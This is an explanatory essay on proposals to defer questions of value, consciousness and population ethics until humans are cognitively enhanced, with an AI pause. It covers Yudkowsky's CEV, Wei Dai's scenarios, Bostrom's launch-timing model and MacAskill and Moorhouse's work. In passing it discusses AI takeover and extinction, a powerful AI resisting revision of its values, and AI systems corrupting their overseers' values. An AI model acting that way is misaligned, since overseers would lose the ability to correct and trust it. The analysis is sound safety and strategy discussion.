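# Deferring unsolved philosophical questions until humans are cognitively enhanced

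## What the proposal is and who has made it

Several writers on the long-term future have proposed that humanity leave its hardest philosophical questions open until people much more intelligent than anyone alive can work on them. The questions concern value, ethics, consciousness and rational choice. The extra intelligence would come from genetic technology, brain implants or software copies of human brains. Most versions of the proposal also call for a long halt to advanced AI, so that AI does not force humanity to settle these questions before then.

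Practical decisions can depend on such questions. Suppose a future civilization could send self-copying machines to other stars and run digital minds there on computers powered by starlight. It would have to decide whether to fill every galaxy it could reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) of a future with "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives" (an octillion is a 1 followed by 27 zeros).

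The value of the project depends largely on whether digital minds would feel anything. If running the right program is enough for experience, the project would create octillions of beings whose lives can go well or badly. If experience requires living tissue, it would fill space with machines that feel nothing and use up energy that could have supported creatures that do.

If the minds would be conscious, the civilization needs a view on population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. Suppose a small future has 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 100, and a large one has an octillion minds, each with a welfare of 1, where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. On a theory that adds up welfare, the large future is better by a factor of a thousand trillion (10<sup>27</sup> versus 10<sup>12</sup>). On a theory that averages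 welfare, the small one is better by a factor of 100. On a third kind of view, creating a happy person benefits nobody, since no one would have missed out otherwise, so the octillion extra lives are no reason to build the minds.

The decision also raises questions about rational choice. A one-in-a-million chance that the minds would suffer, multiplied by an octillion, is still 10<sup>21</sup> suffering minds in expectation, and theorists disagree about whether such a number should determine a decision. All of these questions depend on the nature of morality. If moral claims describe facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, the whole civilization could agree and be wrong. If they depend on what people would want after reflection, somebody has to specify which people and what kind of reflection, and different starting points may lead to different answers.

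Deferral means leaving a question like these unanswered, and avoiding decisions that presuppose an answer, until better-equipped thinkers exist. Keeping the machines at home would be deferral, but launching them while philosophers continue an open-minded debate would not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a related argument that some very old questions can wait for more capable successors while people now attend to urgent ones.

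### How much more intelligent

Cognitive enhancement is any deliberate increase in a living or future person's ability to solve problems by thinking. This definition includes drinking a cup of coffee, so the proposal needs a way to measure how large an enhancement is, and its supporters mostly use IQ.

Test designers scale IQ so that a reference population averages 100 and one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. Scores roughly follow a bell curve, so rarity increases much faster than the score. About one person in 44 reaches 130, two standard deviations above the average. About one in 740 reaches 145, and about one in 32,000 reaches 160.

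Strong enhancement means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points. A gain of 50 points would take an average person to 150, which about one person in 2,300 reaches without enhancement. It would take someone who starts at 145 to 195, which on the bell curve corresponds to about one person in eight billion, roughly the world's population. No test can measure a score that high, because no reference group contains enough such people to calibrate it. The score indicates only how rare the ability would be, so it doesn't tell us what a person with that ability could do.

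The debate also uses two terms from AI research. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Both matter here because a superintelligence with power over the future would be the most likely means of carrying out a decision such as the one about the galaxies, and its goals would imply an answer to the underlying questions even if nobody had thought it through.

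### The versions

In the oldest version, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, a superintelligence would work out what humankind would want under better conditions and act on that, without enhancing anyone. He was asking what goal to give a superintelligence, assuming its makers could give it any goal they liked. He distrusted every list of moral principles that a programmer might write, including his own. He wrote that if he dared to set down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong.

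Yudkowsky introduced the idea with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses wrongly and asks for box A. In a plain sense, Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent Extrapolated Volition extends that sense of wanting to everyone alive. The AI would model their minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It would then act where these wishes agree.

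Three quantities, which he called ad hoc, describe how far to trust such an estimate. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he or she is now. In his first statement of the rules, a future self too distant for anyone today to understand might still stop something, but would need much stronger agreement to make something happen. Later in the same document he made this rule an optional part of the design. Where people's extrapolated wishes do not converge, the AI should keep options open and wait for humanity to decide.

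The scheme itself raises the problem of consciousness again, because the AI has to model people to predict what they would conclude, and a sufficiently detailed model might be a person. Yudkowsky wanted to rule out sentient models, but he worried that excluding them could bias the prediction, or make it impossible on questions such as what counts as a sentient simulation.

This version doesn't require AI development to stop. Builders first create the superintelligence, which then does the extrapolating. The deferred question, what a good future contains, is as broad as it could be. But the builders must already have solved alignment. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on the explanatory website Arbital, proposes trying the idea with an extremely advanced AI only if one is extremely confident of being able to align it on complicated targets.

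Samantha Atkins, an early reader of Yudkowsky's, asked him why humanity should not improve itself instead. He answered that the best solution he could then imagine was to let the AI's arrangements hold for a while, "to give humanity a breathing space to grow up". Four years later he still leaned toward building AI first. In a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) questioned the assumption that enhancement was the easier and safer route. He wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced people built a friendly AI before anyone else could build a dangerous one, but that if AI turned out to be easier to make, waiting for enhanced people could be fatal. He was not very confident in this view, and added that he might switch jobs if a good enough method of enhancement appeared.

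Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, took the other side. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, a 2011 essay, he argued that there must be some level of intelligence below which people have a negligible chance of building a superintelligence that is friendly to human values. Present humans seemed to him just barely smart enough to build an unfriendly one, and it would be surprising if the two thresholds were the same. He also thought that the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident follows an upside-down U as the builders' intelligence increases, presumably because the least intelligent builders can't make a working AI and the most intelligent see the danger, while those in between can build one without understanding it.

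In 2011 he proposed using cloning or embryo selection to raise more people of the caliber of the mathematician John von Neumann, which he put at an IQ of 180 and above. Meanwhile the world would try to delay all significant AI work until those children had become adult researchers. He mentioned drugs, surgery and software copies of brains as alternatives. He thought that if the effort ended in disaster, the resulting future would be more likely to reflect at least some human values than the future left by a disastrous AI project. He responded to Yudkowsky's worry about waiting by arguing that trying to build a friendly AI has drawbacks too. If friendly AI is much harder than enhancement and unfriendly AI is not, the attempt draws resources away from enhancement and makes unfriendly AI more likely to come first.

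By late 2025 Wei Dai had a fuller plan, centered on philosophy. He wants an AI pause (an enforced halt to developing more capable general-purpose AI) and genetic enhancement of human intelligence. The enhanced people would begin with metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and whether and why it reaches truth. They would also solve the other parts of AI safety. They could then hand the remaining philosophical questions to a superintelligence, or decide for themselves what to do next.

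Metaphilosophy comes early in that plan because anyone who asks a superintelligence whether octillions of digital minds would be a good thing will need a way to tell a correct answer from a persuasive one. Philosophers have no procedure comparable to checking a mathematical proof line by line, and solving metaphilosophy might provide one. Wei Dai does not object to letting machines do philosophy. When he heard of superintelligence, getting answers to his favorite problems was among his first hopes, and he then asked himself how to make sure the answers would be right.

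Yudkowsky has since come to favor enhancing humans first, though for a narrower purpose than Wei Dai's. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone. In an online supplement to the book, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they discuss what humanity might do after shutting down development of the most capable general AI systems. They favor enhancing human researchers until they can solve alignment.

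On this account, present researchers' inability to tell good ideas from bad ones is a bigger problem than a lack of ideas. A researcher's belief that they have solved alignment is weak evidence that they have. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation with alchemy. In principle, a person could tell the difference between knowing how to turn lead into gold and merely thinking they know, but the alchemists reliably failed to. Chemistry survived their mistakes because people can usually try again after a failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there would be no second attempt after a failed superintelligence. They cite Einstein as evidence that a better kind of thinking is possible, since he picked out general relativity from slight empirical hints, long before satellite clocks could have confirmed it. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they are rationalizing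 and stop expecting a clever idea to work when it will not.

The plan needs many such researchers and gives them years or decades to work. It cannot run alongside an AI race, because even people well beyond Einstein's level probably could not design a safe superintelligence in the time a race would allow. The shutdown therefore comes first, and it covers only general AI. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect biomedical research to continue, with help from AI systems confined to narrow tasks. They call the enhancement half of the plan very uncertain, describe it as one of several paths humanity should explore, and invite people who dislike it to support the shutdown anyway.

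Yudkowsky and Soares want to postpone building superintelligence and have enhanced people work out how to build it so that it is aligned and stays aligned. They do not ask those people to settle population ethics or explain consciousness. A reader could accept their whole case and still think that ordinary philosophers, or everyone together, should decide what to do with the galaxies.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, of the Berkeley Genomics Project, shares their fear of AI but puts more emphasis on philosophy and much more on numerical targets. He publishes online as tsvibt and calls enhancement "human intelligence amplification". In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he argued that steering the creation of general AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that the present population cannot solve in the few decades available. He therefore set a goal of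 creating many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean. By his figures, about one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a trillion is seven. He would stop at seven because altering the process that makes humans is risky, and going further would add needless risk.

Seven standard deviations above the mean is an IQ of 205. This is much stricter than strong enhancement as defined above, since a gain of 50 points reaches 205 only from a start of 155. Benson-Tilsen treats IQ as a very imperfect measure of the abilities he wants, which include wisdom, taste and judgment. He has also used a looser standard, describing strong amplification in *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* (2026) as "enabling people to be geniuses or world-class geniuses if they so choose". That post was about a grant round by the Survival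 and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker, for work on human self-enhancement and empowerment. The fund planned to give between $2 million and $4 million in 2026, a sum that suggests how small the field still is. Benson-Tilsen was one of the advisers recommending grants.

Benson-Tilsen also differs from Yudkowsky and Soares over who should get the technology. They imagine a carefully chosen group of researchers inside a well-designed institution, while he wants enhancement open to anyone. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* defines the whole project as "enabling people to be smarter if they want". In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that societies usually rely on a moral majority to restrain the few who would do harm. If only a few people can use a powerful technology, the harmful few may capture it, or its users may turn harmful once nobody can restrain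 them. If everyone can use it, the majority's power to restrain harm also grows.

In the same essay, Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement might reduce the danger from AI even if nobody ever commissioned a team of geniuses to solve alignment. With millions of very able people already curing diseases and inventing things, companies and governments would have less reason, and less of an excuse, to gamble on superintelligence. More people would recognize the danger for themselves. He also expects extra intelligence to favor a good outcome, because a good outcome takes more understanding than a bad one. He acknowledges the worry that some of the new geniuses would build the AI he fears. In the meantime he supports a pause, and he doubts that anyone can be confident that general AI will arrive soon.

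### The argument in six premises

Wei Dai's version comes closest to the idea of deferring philosophy, and the others share most of its structure. The general argument has six premises and concludes that humanity should avoid decisions that presuppose answers to its deepest questions, and should use the time to produce people better able to answer them.

1. **Present people cannot answer these questions reliably.** The word "reliably" matters. Somebody alive today may well hold the correct theory of population ethics. The premise is that nobody can tell who it is, much as an onlooker in 1600 could not have picked out the one alchemist who was right about lead, had there been one.

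2. **Humanity can postpone the decisions at acceptable cost.** A question can stay open forever without harm, but a decision that depends on it may have a date attached. For most supporters this premise includes the AI pause, because a superintelligence built next year would bring the date forward.

3. **Greater intelligence would improve the answers.** This does not follow from the first premise. People might fail at a question because they lack evidence, because their interests distort their judgment, or because it has no answer, and a higher IQ may not cure any of these.

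4. **Enhancement can be strong enough, and can come soon enough.** Size and speed may pull against each other. A method that works on embryos could have large effects and would still need a generation to produce adult thinkers, whereas a method for adults would save the time and might do much less.

5. **Enhanced people would hold trustworthy values and legitimate authority.** A person can have excellent values and no right to decide for everybody else. Benson-Tilsen's demand for open access speaks mainly to authority. Yudkowsky and Soares lean more on values when they say that people, unlike AI systems, come with ordinary human motives already in place. The premise bears its heaviest load in the branch of Wei Dai's plan where the enhanced people decide for themselves what to do next.

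6. **No other route is better, AI above all.** Ordinary philosophers might make enough progress if they had a few more centuries, or better institutions might get more out of the intelligence that people already have. The main rival is a machine that does the thinking. Someone who favors Coherent Extrapolated Volition can accept the first three premises in full and part company here, since in that scheme the AI estimates what wiser people would conclude and nobody has to become wiser first.

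## Which questions can wait, and what waiting costs

The best-known argument for putting philosophy off comes from the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on smarter-than-human machines. Bostrom treats a discovery as making an answer available sooner. If a mathematician proves a theorem in 2030 that somebody else would have proved in 2050, the proof is worth whatever people can do with the theorem in those twenty years, which is often very little. Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, shows that its winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it.

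Much of philosophy seems able to wait. People have argued about free will for over two thousand years and can probably go another fifty without an answer. Bostrom also expects superintelligence, or "even just moderately enhanced human intelligence", to outperform today's thinkers on fundamental questions. AI safety can't wait, because a method for controlling a superintelligence is worthless if people find it only after the superintelligence is built. *Superintelligence 29*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, reports his conclusion that people should work on the problems with deadlines and leave the timeless ones for later.

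Bostrom's argument is about where to put research effort, and it gives a young metaphysician a reason to change fields. Deferral also requires humanity to avoid acting on an answer in the meantime, and the argument doesn't show that this is possible. It also leaves open whether the successors who take up the questions should be enhanced people or machines. One member of the reading group objected that the hardest problems in the book are themselves about value, and that a world dictator who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction would slow down science until philosophy caught up. If that is right, there is limited time to answer some very old philosophical questions.

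### A test for whether a question can wait

A question can safely wait if no one will soon have to make a decision that depends on the answer, or if people can undo the decision later. In either case, carrying on as before must not already amount to an answer. For example, someone who eats meat every day while undecided about whether animals matter has not deferred the question in practice.

Pure metaphysics can easily wait. Nobody has to decide whether numbers exist before building a bridge, and a wrong guess would do no damage. But a metaphysical question can become urgent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) ask what would count as death for a digital being that can branch into several copies and be restored from a saved file with its memories intact. Philosophers have treated such puzzles about personal identity as thought experiments,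 but a legislature that wanted to protect such beings from killing would need an answer.

The question of whether AI systems now in use have moral status cannot be deferred entirely. Running them as ordinary software assumes that they have no interests that matter enough to treat them differently. If that is wrong, a later change of policy would not undo the harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that commercial pressure distorts the evidence in both directions. Companies that sell artificial companions gain from systems that seem to have feelings, while companies that sell labor gain from systems that deny having any. Erring toward generosity also carries risks. Granting AI systems more freedom could make it easier for them to take control from humans, and a rule of one vote per running copy would give most political power to whichever system copied itself fastest. People can still defer part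 of the question. For example, keeping old systems in storage costs little and would let a wiser society make amends to some of them.

Choosing the values of a powerful AI is harder to postpone, because the system will behave in some way even if its developer declines to choose them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. It needs a rule for what to do when a presidential order may be unconstitutional, including how confident it must be before it refuses. Whether people can reverse the choice depends on the engineering. Developers can give the system provisional values and revise them if they can retrain it, but if it is powerful and resists revision, they may never be able to change its initial values.

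The question of how to divide resources in space can wait longer, but the result would be unusually permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could reach about 10 billion galaxies, and that sending a one-kilogram probe toward each at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. They also think settlers could defend a star system fairly easily against later arrivals, so the first allocation might last indefinitely. Without any rule, whoever launches first takes what they can reach, which would in effect settle the question of who should own it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a treaty against sending such probes without wide approval. This would keep the question open, but the treaty would have to exist before anyone was ready to launch.

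### Problems that arrive before the successors do

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, with one hard-to-reverse decision after another. They consider a shortcut that appeals to many people in AI safety: working only on alignment. The argument for it is that if alignment fails, AI takes over and nothing else matters, and if it succeeds, the aligned AI can solve the remaining problems.

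They accept this reasoning for some tasks. Searching by hand for new drugs has little point if an AI will soon do it thousands of times faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping human preferences, because these will probably come late.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject waiting when a problem would arrive before the AI that could help solve it. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. That group would then own the wiser AI that came later, and nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. Some opportunities also close early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and terms of office last for years, so the people in charge at the critical moment may already have their jobs. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and they noted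 that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years.

Another kind of opportunity lasts only while the outcome is uncertain. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. They could agree to share while neither knows who will build superintelligence first, but once that is known, the winner would have no reason to sign.

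These reasons concern leaving problems to a superintelligence, but they also apply to leaving them to enhanced people, who would probably take longer to arrive. A pause in AI would delay some of the decisions on the list, but it would do less to delay those that depend on biology, rockets or ordinary politics.

### Wei Dai's five scenarios

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) considered what could happen if AI arrives while deep philosophical questions are still open. He thought a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many of them, and he listed the ways he knew of that things might still go well. The last two came from other people and made him slightly more optimistic.

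1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI. The AI then solves the problems itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or simulates people and has them do the work.
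4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone settles space. Humanity then spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AI.
5. AI systems are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AI systems keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have the answers.

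People today seem unable to solve every philosophical problem in advance. Programming metaphilosophy into an AI is difficult for the same reason, since metaphilosophy is also a philosophical problem. Dai thought the most obvious way of training an AI on human philosophy was riskier than leaving the work to humans. Stopping technological development requires worldwide coordination. Relying on corrigible AI works only if enough users care about philosophy and nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime. Competition between developers and the weaknesses of human judgment that Dai calls human safety problems make every route harder. His 2019 list doesn't include enhancement, which would be a variation on the first two scenarios, with better philosophers doing the work before the AI exists.

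A commenter, Shmi, replied that lists of the only possible ways to do something usually show a lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed the ways people had thought of so far, and that when every plausible approach looks hard, that is evidence the problem is hard. Shmi accepted that it was some evidence but offered a counterexample from physics. The equations of the quantum theory of electromagnetism give infinite results at a certain point, which appeared to be a fatal flaw, and Soviet physicists rejected the approach for years. Other physicists found a way to calculate around the flaw and got the most precise theory in science, though its mathematical foundations are still unsound. Perhaps AI alignment could also succeed without anyone settling its foundations.

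Another commenter, William_S, distinguished a pretty good future from the best possible one. Many happy people living for a very long time might need little philosophy, even if the ideal future needs a great deal. Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of getting lucky in this way, but he didn't think anyone trying to minimize existential risk should rely on it. William_S concluded that philosophy deserved more effort because large amounts of value were at stake, but he did not accept that humanity was doomed to a bad future without it. That seems a fair reading of the argument, which shows that ignorance may lose a great deal of value. The size of the loss depends on how far a merely pleasant future would fall short of the best possible one.

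Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was very uncertain but expected corrigible AI to "just work" with enough careful people overseeing it. Dai objected that AI could corrupt people's values, on purpose or by accident. If companies compete for customers, their systems must serve users who aren't careful. If the companies keep control instead, they hold enormous power, which also corrupts. In a fast-changing world, an AI might also have to ask its overseers many questions, some of which could distort what the overseers want.

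Shah replied that most of these dangers exist without AI, and that a corrigible AI could hold back risky questions until it and its overseers had a theory of how values become corrupted. They could also work on metaphilosophy together. Dai doubted that an AI would help much with metaphilosophy if people had made little progress on it beforehand, especially compared with how much it would speed up technology. He expected the market to pay for technical ability and neglect philosophical ability. Shah suspected that the gap between the two might narrow, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and AI therefore has more room to improve on them, but he called his intuitions on this extremely fragile. In 2019, neither had evidence that could settle the disagreement.

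### The long reflection

The long reflection is a scenario in which humanity first makes itself safe from extinction, then works out its values before taking any irreversible step. Dai believed he had taken the idea from an interview MacAskill gave to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, though he wasn't sure who had first suggested it. He thought it fairly likely that humanity would need at least a hundred years, and for planning purposes he saw little difference between a hundred years and a million.

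The difference matters for one objection to deferral, which is that a society keeps changing while it waits. It can lose values it would have wanted to keep, and it can reach lock-in, where a choice about the future can no longer be reversed. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several technologies that would make lock-in easier. Reliable lie detection would expose dissenters. Software soldiers and officials would always be loyal. Parents could alter their children's minds to prevent them from ever questioning the family religion. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty that machines would enforce forever, even if both came to regret it.

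A long reflection might also require the kind of institution most likely to cause lock-in. A 10,000-year ban on launching space probes would need a world authority that could enforce it on every country and company, and that lasted longer than any government in history. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time if there were no rival states and AI maintained it. People of this century would write that constitution, so it could preserve their mistakes.

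The longer a reflection lasts, the greater the risk that some group entrenches its views permanently. Suppose the chance of this is 1% in any century. A reflection lasting 200 years has a 98% chance of avoiding it, one lasting 10,000 years has a 37% chance, and one lasting a million years has practically none. The 1% figure is illustrative, and a society that took the danger seriously might reduce it over time. Even so, a long wait is safe only if the yearly risk of lock-in becomes extremely small, so there is a lot to gain from thinkers who could finish sooner. The risk of lock-in is also a weaker objection to reflecting than it may look, because the alternative is to take the irreversible steps now.

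### Deaths, other dangers and coercion

Waiting can harm people even if the reflection goes well. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or nearly 1.9 billion over thirty years. An aligned superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging, and it might also end much human and animal suffering. Delay is worst for the old and the sick, who may die before it ends, and for the poor, who have more to gain from a richer world.

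Other catastrophes can happen in the meantime. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as examples of dangers a superintelligence might have averted. Its rule of thumb is that delaying AI tends to reduce the total risk of extinction when the risk from AI is large compared with all the others, and tends to increase it when the risk from AI is small. For example, if the other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, waiting thirty years adds about a 3% chance of extinction. The wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI from 50% to 10%, but not if that risk was only 2% to begin with.

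Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause in AI development could backfire. Research might move to secret programs or to the least cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could turn AI into a mainly military technology. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress would be explosive when the pause ended. A strictly enforced world agreement would avoid some of these problems, but it would need a powerful apparatus of control, which he fears could lead toward global totalitarianism.

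Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer slows down for as long as its lead allows, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends by itself. He puts that lead at a few months at present. Waiting for enhanced people would take far longer than any such lead, so it would need the kind of pause that carries the most risk of coercion. It might also become a permanent ban, because each new generation of healthy decision-makers could find its own reasons to put off superintelligence again.

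### Bostrom's model of when to launch

To estimate how long a delay would be worthwhile, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a risky operation now or wait for a better surgeon. Waiting makes the operation safer, but the patient may die first. His model counts only the years of life remaining to people alive today.

He assumes that without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, a yearly death rate of 1 in 40. After a successful launch, everyone permanently has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year, and so can expect to live another 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives a longer life expectancy if the chance of failure is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years.

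In the fuller version, safety research reduces the chance of failure by a constant percentage each year. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the chance of failure today, m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r the continuous rate at which the chance of failure falls. The launch date that maximizes life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ]

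and if this is zero or less, the best time is now. When safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which Bostrom calls moderate progress, the results are as follows.

| Chance of failure if launched today | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | None |
| 20% | 8.1 months |
| 50% | 9.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years |

In the 50% case, a 10% yearly reduction in risk gives r = 0.105, and the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then the chance of failure has fallen to about 19%, and about a fifth of the people alive today have died. Average life expectancy is about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting 50 years would make the launch almost perfectly safe but would reduce the average to about 430, because most of today's population would have died before it.

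If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best wait in Bostrom's 50% case becomes 11.3 years. In a version of his model with several stages, safety research goes fastest just after researchers have a complete system to study, so he favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. Long waits are best only if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, or if medicine finds another way to keep people alive. If a treatment for aging were on the way, he says, it might make sense to launch in 50 years. This matters for the shutdown Yudkowsky and Soares propose, because it would let biomedical research continue, and success in that research would make waiting much less harmful.

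The model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, which he set aside for later work. It therefore gives the same result for a launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill half the population. Anyone who cares about the people who might be born later should find the chance of extinction much worse. Bostrom notes that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. Replying to critics of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that the view he had modeled, on which only existing people count, is correct, though he thought it might be one part of a more plausible view.

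The proposal would defer questions in population ethics, including whether only existing people count. A government that used this model to set its launch date would already have answered that question. Bostrom also excludes infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds, and he treats any launch that people survive as a success. A superintelligence that kept everyone healthy for 1,400 years while filling the galaxies with miserable digital minds would therefore score as well as a perfect one.

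The model also omits the possibility that matters most to supporters of enhancement, which is that researchers themselves could get better. It only lets safety research speed up or slow down from one stage to the next. Suppose the chance of failure today is 95%, and ordinary researchers can do nothing to reduce it. Launching now gives an average of 70 more years of life. Now suppose enhanced researchers start work after 25 years, halve the risk every year, and launch after five years of work. With Bostrom's death rates, average life expectancy rises to about 660 years, even though more than half of the people alive today would die during the wait. But if ordinary researchers could remove 10% of the risk each year, launching after 15.5 years would raise it further, to about 790 years. On these numbers, the case for waiting a generation depends on how much better enhanced people would be at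 the work than ordinary researchers.

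## Whether more intelligent people would be better at philosophy

Enhanced people might do philosophy faster, finishing in ten years what would otherwise take a hundred. They might also reach more accurate conclusions, or be better at recognizing when they don't have an answer. These abilities are separate, since a philosopher can work quickly and still make mistakes, or solve nothing and still reliably recognize that the questions remain open.

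Greater intelligence speeds up only the part of the work that consists of thinking. If it made 60% of a project ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the project would still take 46% of the original time. In philosophy, the rest may include waiting for new material from outside the field. A commenter on Wei Dai's November 2025 essay *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* pointed out that probability theory came from games of chance and the theory of computation from practical calculation. Both later became important to philosophers, and the commenter suspected that people who only philosophized would not have got as far.

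Answering philosophical questions accurately takes judgment as well as speed. Dai pictures a philosophical debate as a tree of arguments and counterarguments that grows exponentially. If each argument gets three replies, the tenth round contains about 59,000 arguments and the twentieth about 3.5 billion. Someone who could read a thousand times as many arguments would get only about six rounds deeper. Philosophers therefore have to judge which arguments to pursue and when to stop. Dai notes that philosophers who have read the same literature can still reach very different conclusions.

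Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for enhancement on the ability to tell correct theories from wrong ones. They expect that enhanced researchers might still make plenty of mistakes but would stop being systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose one proposed theory in a hundred is correct, and a thinker accepts 90% of the correct theories they examine and 30% of the wrong ones. Only about 3% of the theories they accept are correct. If they accepted just one wrong theory in a thousand, and the same share of correct ones, about 90% of the theories they accepted would be correct.

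Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about alignment, where people would notice a failure, though possibly too late to survive it. A civilization with a false theory of consciousness could fill galaxies with unfeeling machines and never discover its mistake. Because such errors can go unnoticed, the ability to tell when they are wrong is very valuable for philosophers, but it is also hard to practice, since they rarely get a result that corrects them.

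### Why philosophers disagree

In 2020 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers sent the PhilPapers Survey of philosophical views to about 7,700 colleagues, and 1,785 replied. On the mind, 52% accepted or leaned toward physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical, and 32% accepted or leaned toward the opposite view. On morality, 62% favored the view that there are moral facts and 26% opposed it. Each of the three main families of ethical theory had between 31% and 37% support. Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice in which a very good predictor has filled a box according to what it expects the player to do; 39% preferred one answer and 31% the other. The proposal would defer several of these questions.

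Chalmers asked in a 2015 article why philosophers converge so little. Physicists also disagree at the frontier, but they agree on a large body of established theory. Chalmers observed that an argument for a strong philosophical conclusion nearly always has a premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much. If that is the main reason for disagreement, greater intelligence might help philosophers find premises that nobody could sensibly deny, but it might also help them find cleverer ways to reject each other's premises.

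Agreement among enhanced philosophers would not prove much either. Chalmers does not think consensus would mean philosophers had reached the truth, and he believes the physicalist majority is probably mistaken, according to Philosophy Now's *The P Word*. If enhanced philosophers all came to the same view, other people would still want to know whether insight or a shared education had produced it. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, describes persistent skepticism about taking an expert's word on philosophical questions. Most people believe physicists about the mass of the electron, but few would change their moral theory because someone cleverer told them to. Enhanced people could therefore be right and still fail to persuade anyone.

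Colin McGinn's more pessimistic explanation is that some problems are beyond the human mind. He borrowed the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, and "mysteries", which they are not. In his 1989 article *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, McGinn placed the relation between mind and brain among the mysteries. Species differ in which properties of the world they can perceive, and he thought they also differ in which concepts they can form. People know consciousness through introspection, which shows them nothing of the brain, and they know brains through the senses, which show them nothing of consciousness. McGinn argued that neither route leads to the property that connects the two.

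In *Problems in philosophy*, McGinn (1993) offered a general diagnosis, the CALM conjecture ("combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings"). He proposed that people understand a thing by dividing it into simple elements and finding the laws that govern how they combine, as chemists explain liquid water by the behavior of its molecules. In his view, consciousness, the self and free will have perfectly natural explanations, but these do not take that form.

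If McGinn is right, the kind of enhancement matters more than the amount. Yudkowsky and Soares find it reassuring that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture as everyone else. On McGinn's view, this is also a reason to expect them to get stuck on the same problems. At most, they might establish that such a problem is a mystery, and then there would be no point in waiting for a human answer.

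Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry object in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that McGinn's arguments support only the weaker claim that people may be unable to get a satisfying intuitive grasp of the answer. People could still be able to represent a true theory without such a grasp. Physicists are in roughly that position with quantum mechanics, which they use successfully while still arguing about what it means. On this account, people with good enough theoretical tools may be able to solve the mysteries, and enhanced people could help by building those tools.

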